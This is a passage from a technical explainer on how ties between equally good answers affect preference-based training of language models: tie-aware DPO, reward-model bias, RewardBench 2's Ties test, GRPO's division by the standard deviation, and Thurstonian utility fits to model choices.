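The second term always moves the difference towards zero, by at most ln((1 + ν²)/2ν), which is 0.51 in the table's example. That is substantial, because most differences in the dataset Liu and colleagues discuss lie between −0.6 and 2.94. The error doesn't change the order of the answers, so it does no harm if a system only picks the highest score. It matters when training averages scores or weighs them against something else, because the differences between scores are wrong.

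### Ties in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the language model's own probabilities as scores. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives an answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gave it, the score of y is

β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model near the original. Ordinary DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, and Chen and colleagues replaced that formula with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's.

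The experiments covered translation and summarisation. A model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two closest in quality formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse at almost every distance from the original model, which supports the practice of discarding them. When either of the new formulas was used with the tied pairs, the trained model performed about as well as with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and it stayed closer to the original.

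They also made the models better at recognising ties. On new translations, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs identified 87.1% of clear pairs but only 33.1% of tied ones. The Rao–Kupper version, trained on both kinds, identified 74.5% of clear pairs and 71.7% of tied ones.

A tie in the data doesn't teach the model to give two answers equally often. If p is the true probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂, the ideal result of DPO is

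π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

For a tie, p is 1/2 and the last factor is 1, so if the original model gave y₁ three times as often as y₂, the trained model should too. The trained model therefore breaks ties according to the original model's tendencies, including any uneven ones like those of the models that guarded the four servers.

Liu and colleagues tried to correct for ties that labellers had been forced to break. They subtracted the error term in their formula while training a small model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. The correction raised the small model's accuracy on new pairs from 53.3% to 60.4% at the best setting of ν. With a larger model, two AI judges preferred the corrected version's answers in 55.8% and 53.7% of the cases where they named a winner.

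In another experiment, they had two language models mark the pairs in the dataset whose two responses were equally good. Llama 3 marked 847 pairs and Qwen2 marked 3,553, so the number of ties depended heavily on which model did the labelling. The advantage of training with ties grew with the share of tied pairs and was largest when the data contained only ties. Ordinary DPO is a weak baseline in that case, since it can learn only from the winners of pairs that the labelling model marked as equal. Neither group used ties marked by people, which Liu and colleagues call the main limitation of their work.

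### Spurious preferences

If a reward model scores two equally good answers differently, further training turns the difference into behaviour. Training that rewards high scores but penalises distance from the original model has an ideal result in which π(y) is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose a short and a long answer are equally correct and equally common at first, but the reward model scores the long one 0.2 higher. With β at 0.05, the long answer becomes exp(4), or about 55, times as common as the short one, so its share rises from 50% to 98%. Real training usually stops before that point but moves toward it, so the trained model becomes wordier even though no one thought the longer answers were better.

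Chen and colleagues found that ordinary DPO models trained only on pairs with a clear winner mostly gave one translation in a tied pair a probability near 1 of beating the other. At the lowest β, the differences in score between tied translations had a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 13.2. A difference of 13 means odds of more than 400,000 to 1 on a pair scored as almost equal in quality. The Rao–Kupper version of DPO had a mean of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 1.3.

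Training several reward models on the same data can help identify ties. Liu and colleagues cite a study that trained ten such models on HH-RLHF. For a request to set up a running routine, the two answers were slightly different questions about what the user wanted. The average difference in score was 0.0027, but its standard deviation across the ten models was 0.22, so a single model could easily favour either question. But averaging can also hide a real disagreement. Two summaries of the themes of *Oliver Twist* had an average difference of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 0.36, although one lists several themes and the other covers poverty at length. A reader might well prefer one, or be unable to rank them.

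Reward models may also favour a familiar style. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used many reward models, each built from a language model, to score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. Differences in quality between the eight models' answers can't explain this disagreement, because the reward models were scoring the same answers.

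A reward model's preference for longer answers is legitimate if people value the extra detail. Developers can test this by showing people the same pairs of answers that the model scored, with "equally good" as an option, and then checking whether the model tends to score the longer answer higher in the pairs that people call equal.

### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues' benchmark tests for this problem in its Ties part, which has 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model's score on this part combines two requirements. The model must rate every correct answer above every wrong one, and the margin between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the difference between the highest-rated and lowest-rated correct answers.

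Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6, blue 4.1 and the wrong answer, brown, 3.9. The model meets the first requirement but not the second, because blue scores only 0.2 above brown while red scores 0.9 above blue. If brown scored 2.0, the margin between blue and brown would be 2.1 and the model would meet both.

The test doesn't require correct answers to tie. With brown at 2.0, red still scores 0.9 higher than blue, and training on these scores with a β of 0.05 would almost eliminate blue. A high score on the test means that correctness counts for more than the preferences among correct answers, but those preferences can still do harm.

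A revised version of the paper lists these results among the leading models:

| Reward model | Ties | All six parts |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The best model overall was therefore not the best at handling ties. The starting model and the training data both made a large difference. Malik and colleagues' reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 and 56.0 when each was trained on a different dataset, and 87.6 when one was trained on both datasets. A model based on Tulu 3 8B and trained on both scored only 60.6.

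Some of the systems in the table are general language models acting as judges. When Malik and colleagues asked such models to rate answers from 1 to 10, the models often gave several answers the same rating, even though only one was correct. A coarse scale can therefore create ties between right and wrong answers.

Newer results are hard to compare with these. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits the Ties part because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation method. *VERA* (2026) has judges select answers without measuring margins, and warns that its Ties scores aren't comparable with the published ones. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 91.8% for a method from December 2025 on its page *Reward Modeling Evaluation on Reward Bench Ties 2*. But this is the share of pairs ranked correctly, which ignores how far apart the correct answers are, and the test was meant to check that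 distance.

### Ties within a group of answers

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models with rewards, compares several answers to the same prompt. If the answers get rewards R₁, …, R_G, with mean m and standard deviation σ, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m)/σ.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

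| Rewards | Advantages | Without dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.0025, −0.0075 |

In the first row σ is zero, so programs add a tiny number to the denominator, and every advantage is zero. The rewards then provide no training signal, whether all four answers are right or all four are wrong. In the third row the last answer is only a hundredth worse than the others, yet training discourages it as strongly as it does the complete failure in the second row.

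This happens because standardising removes the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change an agent's preferences, but GRPO in effect uses a different multiplier for each prompt. A slight difference in politeness on one prompt can then change the model as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer on another.

Exact ties are common when a program marks answers only as right or wrong. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight answers in a group get the same reward 43% of the time. DAPO, a method from 2025, discards such groups and draws new ones until the batch is full. At this success rate, it draws about 1.8 groups for each one it keeps. But it keeps a group with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, because the rewards are not all equal.

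Dr. GRPO, another method from 2025, leaves out the division by σ, as in the last column. The near-tie then has a hundredth of the effect of the real difference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses all three methods as different treatments of σ. Leaving out the division also reduces the effect of rare successes. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one answer in a group of eight differs from the rest, the advantages shrink by a factor of nearly three, and by a factor of up to ten in groups of 64 to 128.

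Dividing by σ can do harm when the rewards are noisy. Suppose four answers are equally good, but an imprecise reward model scores them 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00. After the division, their advantages are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, and these differences are entirely noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers with a Bradley–Terry reward model, but made little difference with rare, reliable rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error in each update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so if the variance falls to a hundredth while the noise stays the same, the bound rises a hundredfold.

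Small groups make the problem worse. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The better answer gets +1 and the other −1 however close they are, so the method forces a winner just as a labelling form without a "tie" option does.

Another example is a recommendation system whose reward is the share of people who named an item. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that if only one list in a group hits an item, that list gets the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named the item or all 40 did. One training run with these rewards broke down after about 850 steps. Another run worked with a control on length, and dividing by σ even helped, so the paper describes the problem as a worst case.

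*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division can also make models overconfident when they predict uncertain events, while the version without it is approximately unbiased. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little effect in a small test on school mathematics. Four variants of GRPO differed by at most 4 percentage points in accuracy after 80 steps, but that is too short a run to support firm conclusions. Overall, the results favour leaving out the division when rewards come from a noisy reward model, but they don't show that dividing is always harmful.

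### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

Researchers have also used comparisons to ask what a language model itself prefers. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes for *Utility Engineering* (2025) and fitted utilities to the choices. They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of each outcome x varies around a mean μₓ with a standard deviation sₓ. In the standard version,

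P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(sₓ² + sᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. They report that the utilities of lotteries come closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes as models get larger.

Under this formula, an exactly even split means the two outcomes have equal mean utilities. A nearly even split is harder to interpret. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time. With the same difference in means but standard deviations of 5, it does so only 56% of the time.

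Small samples add to the uncertainty. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the method to 144 scenarios, asking a model about each of the 10,296 pairs ten times. A model that was indifferent between two scenarios and picked at random would still choose one of them at least seven times out of ten in 34% of cases. The fit reduces this problem by using every comparison that involves a scenario, but an uneven split on a single pair is weak evidence of a preference.

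Ties also affect how well the utilities appear to fit. The education study counts a prediction as accurate if the predicted and observed probabilities are on the same side of 1/2. For a truly tied pair, this happens by chance about half the time. If a fifth of the pairs were exact ties and the fit were perfect on the rest, accuracy on new choices would be only about 90%. Accuracy could therefore rise with model size partly because larger models are less often evenly split between two options, even if their preferences are no more consistent.

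Forced choices can hide preferential gaps in models as well as in people, and the fitted utilities then treat unranked outcomes as ranked or tied. An even split may also come from the order of the options. A model that always picks the first option will seem indifferent if the researchers average over both orders, and will seem to have a strong preference if they use only one.

The sweetening test can help here, but the improvement has to be large enough to detect despite the noise. If two outcomes tie and both standard deviations are 1, an improvement of 0.1 raises the choice rate from 50% to only 52.8%, and it would take about 2,500 answers to detect this reliably. An improvement of 2 raises the rate to 92%. Researchers could look for an improved version of A, called A+, that the model chooses over A about 92% of the time. If A and B are tied and their utilities vary equally, the model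 should also choose A+ over B about 92% of the time. If it still chooses B about half the time, a tie between A and B doesn't explain its choices.
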